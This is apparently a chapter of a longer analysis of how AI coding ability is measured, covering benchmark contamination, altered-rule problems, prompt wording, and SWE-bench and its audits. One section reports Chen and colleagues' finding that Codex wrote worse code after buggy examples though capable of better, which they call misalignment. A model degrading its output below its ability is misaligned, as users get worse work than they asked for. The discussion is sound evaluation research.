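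LiveCodeBench allows a rough comparison of this type. The training data for OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo ended in April 2023, before any of the problems appeared, and the model's scores did not change drastically from month to month. Harder problems therefore can't explain most of DeepSeek's fall. The evidence that Codestral memorised solutions is weaker, because harder problems could more easily explain its 8-point drop.

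The method also needs a steady supply of new problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on an open model from Nvidia, describes version 6 of LiveCodeBench as 454 problems from August 2024 to May 2025. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 85.0% on that version, according to *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026). This is far above 2024 scores, but a model released in 2026 could have trained on all of these problems.

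More recent contests are a better test. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) gives results for five contests of the ICPC, a programming competition for university teams, held between September and November 2025. Seed 2.0 Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, solved 73% of the problems with up to eight tries at each, enough for a gold medal in all five contests. It wrote its programs in C++ from the problem statement alone, without running any code.

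Kadam's test is cleaner still because it uses Codeforces problems newer than the models' training data. Claude Opus 5.5 solved more than two thirds of them, which neither copying nor earlier exposure to the same problems can explain. But the model had surely trained on many related problems, and choosing test problems by date doesn't rule out their influence.

### Changing the rules of familiar problems

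Researchers have also changed a rule in familiar tasks so that the usual code becomes wrong. A model that relies on the usual code will tend to repeat it, even though a programmer who understands the code should be able to adjust.

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, applied this to 1,000 real functions from GitHub. They added a line at the top that swaps the names of two of Python's built-in functions. In their illustration these are `len`, which gives the length of something, and `print`, which displays it:

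```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After the swap, the correct body is `len(print(x))`, not the familiar `print(len(x))`. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to the correct and incorrect versions of each function. Every model they tested in this way, including OpenAI's Codex models, always gave the incorrect version a higher probability. Among the original GPT-3 models, this preference grew stronger with size. The researchers also showed chat models both versions and asked which was correct. Anthropic's Claude models chose correctly 10 to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4%, whereas random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

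The results for the models that only continue text are hard to interpret. Their training rewards predicting what people write, and almost nobody writes `len(print(x))`. Even a model that kept track of the swap might reasonably give that code a low probability. This explanation doesn't apply to the chat models, because they were explicitly asked for the correct program.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, chose a less bizarre change. Python numbers the items of a list from 0, so `x[0]` is the first. They told models to solve HumanEval problems in "ThonPy", an invented language that is the same as Python except that it counts from 1, as the real languages R and MATLAB do. On all 164 problems, GPT-4's score fell from 87.4% to 68.2%. But many solutions never refer to a position in a list and work equally well in both languages. On the 53 problems where the original solution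 would fail in ThonPy, the drop was much larger:

| Model | Counting from 0 | Counting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.9% | 25.1% |
| Claude | 47.6% | 15.7% |
| PaLM-2 | 29.2% | 7.4% |

A model could fail because it misunderstood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues also asked very simple questions about the rule, such as which item a given position refers to. GPT-4 answered 78% of these correctly, or 91% when the prompt told it to reason step by step. Misunderstanding probably explains some of the fall in performance, but not most of it.

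GPT-4 still solved two in five of these problems when the standard solution would have failed, so it was not simply reciting. The four models also kept the same ranking. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can both reason and recite, and that ordinary test scores remain useful. Their arithmetic experiments suggest that a few examples can close much of the gap. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers in base 9 correctly 39% of the time with no examples and 88% of the time with 16.

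People would find these changes awkward too. A Python programmer who had to count from 1 would make mistakes at first, especially if they couldn't run the code. Wu and colleagues suggest that people could correct themselves given enough time, whereas GPT-4 had to write each program in one pass.

In *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024) used a language model to turn existing benchmark problems into new ones, a collection they called EvoEval. Across 51 models, performance fell by an average of 39.4% compared with standard tests such as HumanEval, with drops ranging from 19.6% to 47.7%. The ranking of the models also changed considerably. Xia and colleagues deliberately made some of the problems harder, so the average drop reflects both lost familiarity and added difficulty. The variation between models is more informative, because it suggests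 that some had relied more than others on HumanEval's particular style of problem.

All of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, which mostly answered without long reasoning or a chance to run their code. Coding agents have more ways to handle an unfamiliar language. The 2026 study that reported Kimi K2.5's score tested six agents on four esoteric programming languages, designed to be strange rather than useful. According to its title, leading agents adapted through metaprogramming, which means they wrote programs to generate the code. This is a sensible approach, but it doesn't show how well the underlying model could write the language directly.

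Memorised associations can still mislead models, however. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) found 69 LiveCodeBench problems on which several models did better after a change to the description, often because the change removed a detail that had triggered a familiar but wrong method.

### Whether reuse counts against a model

Programmers routinely copy code from documentation and old projects, and nobody expects them to invent a new way to loop over a list. GitHub's engineer made a similar argument for not counting common code as recitation. Someone who says "I'm taking out the trash" isn't quoting anyone, even though many people have said it before.

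For someone who just wants working code, this is a strong argument. A user who needs a palindrome checker gains nothing from an original one, and much ordinary software combines well-known parts. Spiesberger and colleagues accept a version of it, granting that developers may try to include every common task in the training data and that a model that can't go far beyond those tasks would still be useful. But they say developers should then acknowledge that the test problems are no longer separate from the training data.

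The argument is much weaker when someone uses a demonstration to predict how a model will do on less common work. In the study by Jain and colleagues, a small DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 59.8% on HumanEval+, ahead of Google's much more general Gemini Pro. But on LiveCodeBench's easy problems it scored 26.3%, well behind Gemini Pro. Anyone choosing between them by HumanEval+ scores would have picked the wrong model for new problems, even easy ones.

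Good programmers also notice when a familiar pattern doesn't quite fit, whereas Codex wrote an `is_prime` loop that accepted 1 as prime. Programmers usually know where they copied code from, so they can credit its author or check its licence. Copilot's early users didn't have this information, and GitHub planned to add a search that would show when a suggestion matched public code.

A presenter could remove much of the doubt about memorisation by letting someone in the audience change a well-known task on the spot. For example, after the model has written a palindrome checker, a viewer could ask for one that ignores every third character. Similar code might still exist somewhere, but a model that could only repeat the standard solution would get this one wrong.

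## Changing the prompt: longer, vaguer and faulty descriptions

Presenters usually choose both the task and the wording of the prompt, and the wording can determine the result. When the reporter from The Verge reworded one of Brockman's commands in 2021, Codex kept the game's figure on the screen but flattened it. A model may also fail when a description is longer, leaves something out or follows buggy code. Chen and colleagues tested the effects of length and bugs on Codex, and later researchers have tested all three changes on stronger models.

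### Chains of simple steps

Chen and colleagues wrote 13 one-line instructions for changing a piece of text, each with a line of Python that carries it out. Joining several instructions gives a longer docstring, and joining the matching lines of code gives a correct body. A two-step prompt made from their instructions could look like this:

```python
def change(s: str):
    """Convert the string s to lowercase, then
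    replace all spaces with exclamation points."""
```

Two more instructions make it a four-step prompt:

```python
def change(s: str):
    """Convert the string s to lowercase, then
    replace all spaces with exclamation points, then
    remove every third character, then
    drop the last half of the string."""
```

The longer function is simple, with a body of four short lines in the same order as the docstring, followed by a `return`. Yet each added step cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of two to three. At a factor of 2.5, five more steps would cut the pass rate by a factor of about 98 (2.5⁵), from 50% to about 0.5%.

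Chen and colleagues pointed out that people don't behave like this. A programmer who can code a chain of two such steps should be able to code a chain of any length.

A steady decline could occur even if the model had no special trouble with length. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$, which falls by the same factor with each added step. But a factor of 2.5 means that $p$ is only 0.4, which is implausibly low for a step like converting text to lowercase, since Python does that with one built-in command. Codex presumably made more mistakes on a step inside a chain than on the same step alone. *Compositional Hardness of Code in Large Language Models* (2024) found this effect with pairs of problems from HumanEval and from programming contests. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, was typically less likely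 to solve both in one program than to solve them separately.

Some of the instructions were also unclear. For "remove every third character", the reference code drops the first, fourth and seventh characters, so "abcdef" becomes "bcef". Most people would expect "abde". If the tests followed the reference code, as seems likely, they rejected code that followed the ordinary reading, and a longer chain is more likely to include an unclear step. But this can explain only a small part of the decline. If four of the 13 instructions were this unclear and every chain with one of them failed, five more steps would cut the pass rate about sixfold, far short of a hundredfold.

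Codex also lost track of which operation belonged to which variable. Chen and colleagues gave it a function called `do_work` with four inputs, `x`, `y`, `z` and `w`. The docstring said to add 3 to `y`, subtract 4 from both `x` and `w`, and return the product of all four numbers. Codex wrote:

```python
    t = y + 3
    u = x - 4
    v = z * w
    return v
```

The code never subtracts 4 from `w`, and it computes `t` and `u` but never uses them. For the inputs 5, 1, 2 and 6, the right answer is 1 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, but the function returns 12. The model failed to attach each operation to the right variable, a task researchers call binding. Chen and colleagues found such mistakes especially when a docstring had many operations and variables, and they compared them to the mistakes of image generators that give an attribute to the wrong object.

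Sometimes the description makes binding unnecessarily hard. *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2026) describes a BigCodeBench problem with inputs named `data` and `target`, whose description calls the second one "Destination". Using one name throughout is an easy fix, but it helped only 3% of the prompts that the study improved.

### Combined tasks for newer models

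*DynaCode* (2025) combined short Python problems, mostly from MBPP, into programs of up to five functions that call one another. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 72.2% of the separate MBPP problems under strict tests and 55.4% of the combined ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell from 69.7% to 29.3%. The four models examined more closely did much better when the functions ran one after another than when the calls branched.

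A model can score lower on a combined task because one of the parts is harder, rather than because the parts are combined. In *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (2024), a model had to solve a HumanEval problem and then use its own function to solve a harder one. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 96.2% on the original problems and 76.2% on the extended ones, but the second problem was harder in itself. *VeriContest* (2026) asked for a formal specification, code and a machine-checked proof for each contest problem. GPT-5.5 got the code right 97.5% of the time, the specification 57.2%, the proof 13.8%, and all three together 6.8%. Multiplying the separate rates gives 7.7%, so combining the parts added little difficulty, and most of the difficulty was in the proofs.

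*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) separated carrying out steps from planning them by giving models a task that required no planning. The prompt contained a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. The model then received some of the words and had to add up their numbers. This is closer to running a program than to writing one, but like Codex's chains it consists of easy steps in a given order.

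Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not reliably add more than about six numbers in one reply. The limits for reasoning models, at a success rate of at least 80%, were far higher: 120 numbers for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. Errors still accumulate in these models, only much more slowly. If a model makes no corrections and gets each step right with probability $p$, the chain length at which it succeeds half the time is

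$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

That is 69 steps for $p$ = 0.99 and 693 for $p$ = 0.999. This increase in per-step accuracy makes the possible chain ten times longer, though a short test would hardly detect it.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the idea that errors accumulate. It tested models on chains of simple arithmetic and on reversing lists, and their accuracy was fitted well by a formula in which small amounts of noise add up inside the model. The study suggests that this noise explains the failures better than a basic inability to combine operations does.

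Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CodeWalk*, built harder combinations in October 2026. They took programming problems with known solutions and joined them automatically, so that a model had to solve one, two, three or ten at once. These are the success rates of GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model slightly older than the GPT-6.1 Sol that Kadam tested:

| Task | One | Two | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
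| Fix bugs that share files | 100% | 86.5% | 78.6% | not tested |
| Prove chained functions correct | 94% | 69% | 35% | 0% |
| Judge whether two chained programs are equivalent | 98.8% | 90.2% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Judge how a chained program's running time grows | 68.8% | 65.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |

An extra bug cut the success rate by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2. An extra text operation in Codex's test cut it by a factor of 2 to 3, even though lowercasing a string is much easier than fixing a bug in a real project. An extra function in a proof cut the success rate more than an extra bug did, by factors of 1.4 and then 2.0.

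The declines were also steeper than independent errors would produce. A model that proves single functions correct 94% of the time should prove three correct about 83% of the time, but GPT-5.6-Sol did so 35% of the time. For some of the failures in the bug-fixing task, Fang and colleagues had also tested each bug alone, and GPT-5.6-Sol had fixed every one. Part of the difficulty was that the model saw only a list of failing tests, with no description of the bugs or their number. A programmer would also find that harder than three separate bug reports.

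Models also struggle with long lists of requirements outside programming. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on prompts with up to 12 rules for the answer. The best model followed all the rules less than half the time once a prompt had seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer. Making a plan first didn't help, and letting the model correct itself or try five times moved that limit by only one or two rules.

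### Vaguer descriptions

Akli and colleagues made 3,651 altered descriptions of the problems in HumanEval and 1,055 problems in LiveCodeBench. They used a language model to make three kinds of change: removing one requirement, replacing exact words and names with vaguer ones, and adding typing and formatting errors. A second model checked the results, and three researchers reviewed a sample of 100.

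HumanEval's `intersperse`, for example, inserts a given number between every two neighbouring elements of a list. With that requirement removed, the docstring still included inserting the number into the list but didn't specify where, although its worked example still showed 4 between the elements of `[1, 2, 3]`. The vaguer version renamed the function `place_between` and its inputs `items` and `filler`.

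Ten models then wrote one answer to each description. Their average scores changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Change | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typing and formatting errors | −1.5 | −0.4 |

A missing requirement hurt better models almost as much as weaker ones. GPT-5-mini's score on HumanEval fell from 96.3% to 86.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 95.7% to 86.0%.

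The drop partly measures how much information the change removed, so not all of it should count against the models. With `intersperse`, a careful reader could still work out the rule from the example. But where nothing else in a docstring repeats the missing requirement, a model can follow the description and still fail the tests. LiveCodeBench problems usually give the same information several times, in a description, a list of limits, a format and worked examples, so removing one mention leaves the others. HumanEval docstrings average 231 characters, which leaves little room for repetition.

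The function's name is an important clue. When Akli and colleagues reworded HumanEval's docstrings but kept the original function names, Claude Sonnet 4's score hardly changed, at 96.3%. When they also changed the names, it fell to 89.0%. One small DeepSeek model lost 3.1 points from the rewording and another 9.1 from the renaming. The drop after renaming could be a sign of memorisation, since a model may recall a familiar solution when it sees a familiar name. But a good name also describes the function's purpose, so a person given `place_between` instead of `intersperse` loses some information too.

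Less detail sometimes helped. One LiveCodeBench problem describes cities joined by roads and asks for the shortest trip that visits them all. The answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest route between two cities, because the traveller needn't return along that route. One model subtracted only the longest single road, which gave 14 instead of 11 on the example. After Akli and colleagues deleted the line limiting each road's length to a billion, the model subtracted the longest route. They suggest that the large limit, together with a warning about overflow (numbers too big for the computer to store), had prompted a familiar shortcut that works only for some maps. In another problem, changing "currency" to "resource" led a model to process a chain of exchanges in the right direction.

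These explanations are plausible but hard to confirm, because almost any change to a prompt makes some answers better and others worse. On LiveCodeBench, vaguer wording fixed an average of 41 answers per model and broke 43. Akli and colleagues emphasize the 69 problems that vaguer wording fixed for at least two models, but about 58 would be expected if each model's improvements had fallen on problems at random. When requirements were removed, the number was 27, compared with about 31 expected by chance. Both chance figures are probably too low, because a model can only improve on problems it first got wrong. The counts therefore give little reason to think that particular details were misleading several models at once, though individual cases may still be real. Akli and colleagues describe the study as a source of hypotheses and call for controlled experiments.

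### Asking instead of guessing

Unlike a programmer, a model that has to answer at once can't ask what a vague request means, so it guesses, as Copilot did when the docstring of `parse_expenses` didn't mention blank lines. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) examined bugs in code from DeepSeek and from Anthropic's Opus. The code mostly followed the prompt, but many of the bugs came from details that the prompt left open. The model might drop records that the user wanted to keep, or return a default value where the user expected an error message. A reader could have recognised 169 of Opus's 203 bugs from a plain-language description of what the code did alone, without reading any Python.

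It is hard for a model to decide when to ask the user for clarification. ClarifyGPT, a 2024 system, has a model write several programs for the same request and generates questions where the programs behave differently. If the shortened `intersperse` docstring lost its example too, some programs might add the number at the end of the list and others between the elements, which would be a good reason to ask. However, programs can also differ in ways the user doesn't care about, and *CONTRA* (2026) reports that ClarifyGPT asks many unnecessary questions. *CONTRA*'s method writes programs under different possible answers to a question and checks whether the answer changes what the program does. With a limit of five questions, it identified the important questions more accurately than ClarifyGPT on agents built from four different models.

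By asking questions, an agent can recover most of the performance lost to a vague description. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), an agent could question a simulated user before starting on a software task. With GPT-5 choosing the questions, the agent reached 88% of the performance it had with a full description. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained to ask about what matters most, did as well with 41% fewer questions. Standard tests such as HumanEval don't measure this skill, because they give the model no way to ask questions. *ClarEval* (2026) therefore rewrites HumanEval tasks so that a model has to ask questions before it can code them correctly.

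### Buggy code before the task

Codex's most disputed result concerns faulty prompts. Chen and colleagues took 30 HumanEval problems and wrote a subtly buggy solution to each. This code usually ran without an error message but gave a wrong answer, for instance because a loop stopped one step early. The researchers then tested Codex on 158 HumanEval problems, each preceded by three other problems with solutions. The three solutions were all correct in one version of the prompt and all buggy in the other.

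Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding a comment that told it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with three correct ones.

Chen and colleagues argued that Codex could have done better and called the result a case of misalignment. They defined a model as "capable" of a task if it has the capacity to do it, even a latent one. A model counts as capable if someone can get it to do the task with a better prompt, a small amount of further training, or another method that brings out an existing ability without adding a new one. It also counts if it can do a second task that requires the first. They defined a model as "misaligned" if it produces one thing when the user would prefer another, although it is capable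 of producing what the user wants and of telling which of the two the user wants.

They argued that Codex met the first condition because it wrote better code for the same problems after correct examples. For the second, they assumed, without testing it, that a little training would easily teach Codex to recognise the instruction to write correct code. Their explanation was that Codex learned to continue a file the way similar files continue in its training data. In public code, a file with three bugs is more likely to have a fourth, so a model trained to predict such files learns to add bugs to them.

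The rival explanation is that Codex may have been unable to write good code after such a strange prompt because its training data contained few files like it. The failure would then be a lack of ability. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub has plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bug.

The effect of size supports their explanation less than it first appears to. A larger model should be harder to confuse, but better at noticing that the earlier code is bad and continuing in the same style, so a gap that widens with size seems to point to imitation. But the gap can also widen because larger models start from higher scores. A model that scores 10% after correct examples and 8% after buggy ones has a gap of 2 points, while one that scores 40% and 32% has a gap of 8 points, though both have lost a fifth of their score. A better test would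 precede the task with correct code that is just as unusual. If Codex did equally badly after that, confusion would be the more likely cause.

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, put the bug inside the function that the model had to finish. They took the first part of a correct HumanEval solution and reversed one operator, for example changing a plus to a minus. A CodeGen model with 2 billion parameters finished 54.9% of the functions correctly from the unaltered start and 3.1% from the altered one. It scored 9.3% with no partial code, so giving it the altered code produced worse results than giving it none.

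This was a harsher test than Codex's because the model could not change the faulty line. Sometimes it could still complete the function correctly. One problem asks whether a bank balance ever falls below zero, and the altered code subtracted each transaction instead of adding it. Checking for a balance above zero would have given the right answer, but CodeGen's continuation was wrong. In other cases, a correct continuation may be very awkward or may not exist. When Dinh and colleagues used a second program to find and rewrite the suspicious line first, the score rose to 24.9%, which suggests that having to keep the faulty line caused a good part of the loss.

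*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on real bugs from Java projects. Where programmers had once made a mistake, the models were about as likely to write buggy code as correct code, and 44% of their bugs were identical to the original ones. The projects are public, so the models may have trained on the faulty versions, in which case the bugs were memorised more than copied from the prompt.

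In the nearest later parallel to the Codex experiment, Sinha and colleagues used the adding task. They had models keep a running total over 100 turns and replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones, varying only the number of errors and not the length of the conversation. The more errors there were, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect when the earlier answers were all correct, but they too got worse as errors increased. Prompt length and model size can't explain this decline, which fits the idea that a model continues the pattern in its prompt.

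Reasoning models didn't have this problem. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3 models in reasoning mode stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, which may make a model less likely to continue a bad pattern. The models also worked out each answer afresh without looking back at the earlier ones. The adding task isn't programming, and an agent that edits a faulty program does have to look at the faults. But the result counts against Chen and colleagues' expectation that the problem would persist or get worse with more data, larger models and longer training. It did persist or get worse with size, but a different kind of training removed it, at least for this task.

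### What a failure establishes

When a model writes correct code that it hasn't memorised, this shows what it can do with that prompt. Failure is weaker evidence about its capability, because a different prompt might have worked, especially if the original was badly worded.

Elicitation, the effort to get a model to show what it can do, has changed coding scores by a lot. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) kept the HumanEval+ problems the same and varied only the required format, the role assigned to the model and the urgency of the request. Across 27 combinations, GPT-4o-mini's score ranged from 70.1% to 84.8%, and GPT-4o's from 75.0% to 87.8%. The newer GPT-4.1 models' scores varied by 6 to 7 points. The best and worst of 27 scores will always differ somewhat by chance, so the smaller ranges may be mostly noise, but a range of nearly 15 points probably isn't.

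Light training can raise scores further. The extra training that turned Codex into Codex-S added 9 points on HumanEval, although some of that gain may have come from new skill. New skill is a less likely explanation for the gain Fang and colleagues found. They had Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, attempt their bug-fixing tasks, then trained it only on its attempts that passed the tests. Its success rate on new tasks with two bugs rose from 18.3% to 52.4%. Because the model learned only from its own solutions, the training mostly made it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. On tasks with three bugs, the same training raised the rate only from 7.4% to 12.5%.

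Under Chen and colleagues' definition, a model is capable if some prompt or some light training would bring out the ability, so no number of failures can prove that it is incapable. It's also unclear where bringing out an ability ends and teaching a new one begins. In practice, we can be confident that a model lacks an ability only to the extent that people have tried hard to bring it out.

A convincing claim that a model lacks an ability needs several kinds of evidence. Researchers should try many different prompts and draw many samples, since a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries still has the ability. They should give the model the tools and time that a user would give it, and train it lightly on similar tasks. They should also show that their set-up works, for example by having the model solve an easier version with the same kind of prompt. Codex's chains met this last condition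 because the prompts had the same form whether there were two steps or ten, so the form alone can't explain why Codex did worse on longer chains. But nobody at the time could test Codex with long reasoning or a chance to run its code, and those made a very large difference to later models.

GPT-5.6-Sol failed all 100 tasks that required proofs for ten chained functions, so its true success rate on such tasks is very likely below about 3%. It solved nearly all the single-function versions, and together these results come close to showing that it cannot do the ten-function tasks. The proof checker accepted 19 of its ten-function programs, but all of them left out required parts of the specification. However, the result applies to only one set-up. On the shorter chains, every attempt that ended with a rejected proof had used all ten permitted rounds of repair, so allowing more rounds might have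 changed the scores.

A mathematical proof could in principle settle the matter for every prompt at once. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) discusses a theorem of this kind about transformers, the design behind nearly all language models. It concerns a transformer with $L$ layers, $H$ attention heads per layer (the parts that combine information from different tokens), $d$ numbers per head and $p$ bits of precision for each number. In a single pass through a prompt of $n$ tokens, such a model cannot apply a chain of $L$ functions one after another if

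$$H \times d \times p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

For a model with one layer, the exponent on the right is 1/16. If the product on the left is 1,000, which is small for a modern model, the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 10⁴⁸ tokens, and more layers raise that minimum. The theorem does prove an inability, but only on prompts far longer than anyone will ever write. It also covers only a single pass, and a model that writes out its intermediate steps can avoid the limit.

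## Moving from one function to a whole repository

A programmer who joins an existing project often starts with a report that the program misbehaves, and rarely with a signature and a docstring. The programmer then has to find the cause among hundreds of files before writing anything. Tests that ask a model to write a short function don't include this work.

### What a docstring leaves out

The prompt for HumanEval's `incr_list` contains everything the model needs, and the missing line depends on no other code.

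Compare a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents as a well-posed test item. SymPy has a function called `kernS` that turns text into a mathematical expression. A user reported that it crashed on this input:

```python
kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")
# UnboundLocalError: local variable 'kern' referenced before assignment
```

The error means that Python tried to use the variable `kern` before it had a value. The fix may be small, but the programmer has to open the right file, work out what `kern` is for, and find out which inputs skip the line that sets it. This user's report included the file's location, but many reports don't. Other code already calls `kernS`, so its name, its inputs and its results on all other text have to stay the same. The new code also has to work with the versions of Python and other libraries the project uses.

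Many reports are less clear than this one. Another user noticed that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored an option called `copy`, and asked whether they were missing something. A programmer could make the option work, remove it, or decide that nothing was wrong. The project's developers discussed it and chose to keep the option for a while, with a warning that it would be removed. The original report doesn't include that discussion.

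Unlike `incr_list`, which nobody will need to extend, most project code will have to change later, often for reasons its first author could not foresee.

### Between a function and a project

Researchers have built tests for tasks between a single function and a whole repository in size. BigCodeBench has 1,140 Python functions that need outside libraries, for example to read a file format or draw a chart. When it came out in 2024, the best models scored about 60% and people about 97%.

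ClassEval (2023) is a benchmark of 100 classes, each a group of about four functions and the data they share. GPT-4 wrote about 37% of the classes correctly, although it solved more than 80% of HumanEval. Independent errors would explain some of the drop, since a model that gets each function right 85% of the time would get all four right only 52% of the time. The rest presumably comes from the difficulty of making the functions work together. By 2025 newer models could correctly write 84 to 89% of classes made up for benchmarks like this one, but Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab found that they could do the same for only 25 to 34% of classes from real projects.

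DevEval (2024) removed single functions from 117 real projects and had models write them again. The best model, a version of GPT-4, got 53% right. In all these results, models did worse when the task depended more on the surrounding code. The results are old, though, and according to Kadam, the tests that companies report with new models in 2026 mostly involve whole repositories or agents.

### SWE-bench

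SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues released in 2023, became the most widely cited of these repository tests. Its tasks come from 2,294 resolved GitHub issues in 12 open-source Python projects. Issues are bug reports and requests, and each one came with the pull request that resolved it, a proposed set of changes that included tests and that the project accepted.

A model gets the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix, and has to edit the files without seeing the tests. Graders then run the tests that failed before the real fix and passed after it, to check whether the model solved the problem. They also run tests that passed both before and after the fix, to check whether the model broke something else. A task counts as solved only if all these tests pass. For `kernS`, a new test checks that the text in the user's report now gives the right expression.

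In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the issues. A search program chose which files it saw, and it had to write its changes in one go, without opening another file or running anything. A person would also have struggled under these conditions, so the low score was weaker evidence than it seemed that models could write functions but not do software engineering.

Later results show that poor elicitation accounted for a good part of the very low early scores. OpenAI compared GPT-4's scores on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench, under different scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early scaffold that only retrieved files and 28.3% with a better one.

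By August 2024 the best agents solved 20% of the full set, and OpenAI suspected that some of the remaining tasks were impossible. The scikit-learn issue was one of them. Its hidden test requires a warning about the `copy` option in the exact words the developers chose, which a model could hardly guess.

OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers labelled each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious problem. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject correct solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks in total, probably including some good ones, and used 500 of the rest to create SWE-bench Verified.

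GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in the new set, compared with 16% in the original. The new tasks were somewhat easier on average, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks.

Even the human-checked tasks are small. The developers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 and more than an hour for only 45. A perfect score would therefore mostly show that a model can make short repairs in large projects, which is still much harder than writing `incr_list`.

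### Flawed tests and remembered fixes

Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly at first, then more slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI investigated the slowdown and stopped reporting the benchmark, for reasons it explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them, despite the earlier checking. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one issue asked for the code checker Pylint to show type annotations in its diagrams. The tests import a new function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses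 a different name fails.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the task description. One SymPy pull request fixed three problems with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. Only one of them was in the task description, so models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because they were hard for o3. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set.

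OpenAI's other reason was contamination. SWE-bench uses popular public projects, so the real fixes are likely to be in the training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning contained a reference to Django adding this parameter around version 4.1.

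To check more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the real fix and could vary its approach, and another model judged how much each reply revealed. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's description and fix from little more than its ID. Because GPT-5 could have leaked the fix while questioning the models, OpenAI had a second judge check for this in the strongest cases. The results show that all three models had been exposed to some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

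By 1 September 2026 the leading system had reached 97.00%, according to Kadam, which means it failed only about 15 of the 500 tasks. If OpenAI's audit was right, the system must have passed at least 67 of the 82 or so flawed ones. It might have passed some of those by guessing, since a model that knows a project's habits could come up with `get_annotation` by itself. For many of them, a simpler explanation is that it remembered the real fix. The rise from the low 80s to 97% is therefore weak evidence of better programming.

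### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks from public and private repositories. OpenAI had questioned models about the tasks in both benchmarks to check for contamination. It found fewer and milder signs of it in SWE-bench Pro, where no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after an audit of the 731 public tasks led it to estimate that about 30% were broken. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which describes the audit, also notes that leading models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on these tasks in eight months. In the audit, software first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Coding agents then ran the tests and examined past attempts, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks. Separately, five engineers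 reviewed each of the 286 and found 249 broken.

Many of the faults, such as tests that demand unstated details, had also appeared in the earlier audit. But some tests were too weak and accepted incomplete work. The engineers found such tests in 9.4% of the whole set, and the agents found them in 4.1%. Broken tasks can therefore raise or lower a score. The best model's score of 80.3% means it solved about 587 tasks, but OpenAI estimates that only about 510 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 75 broken ones.

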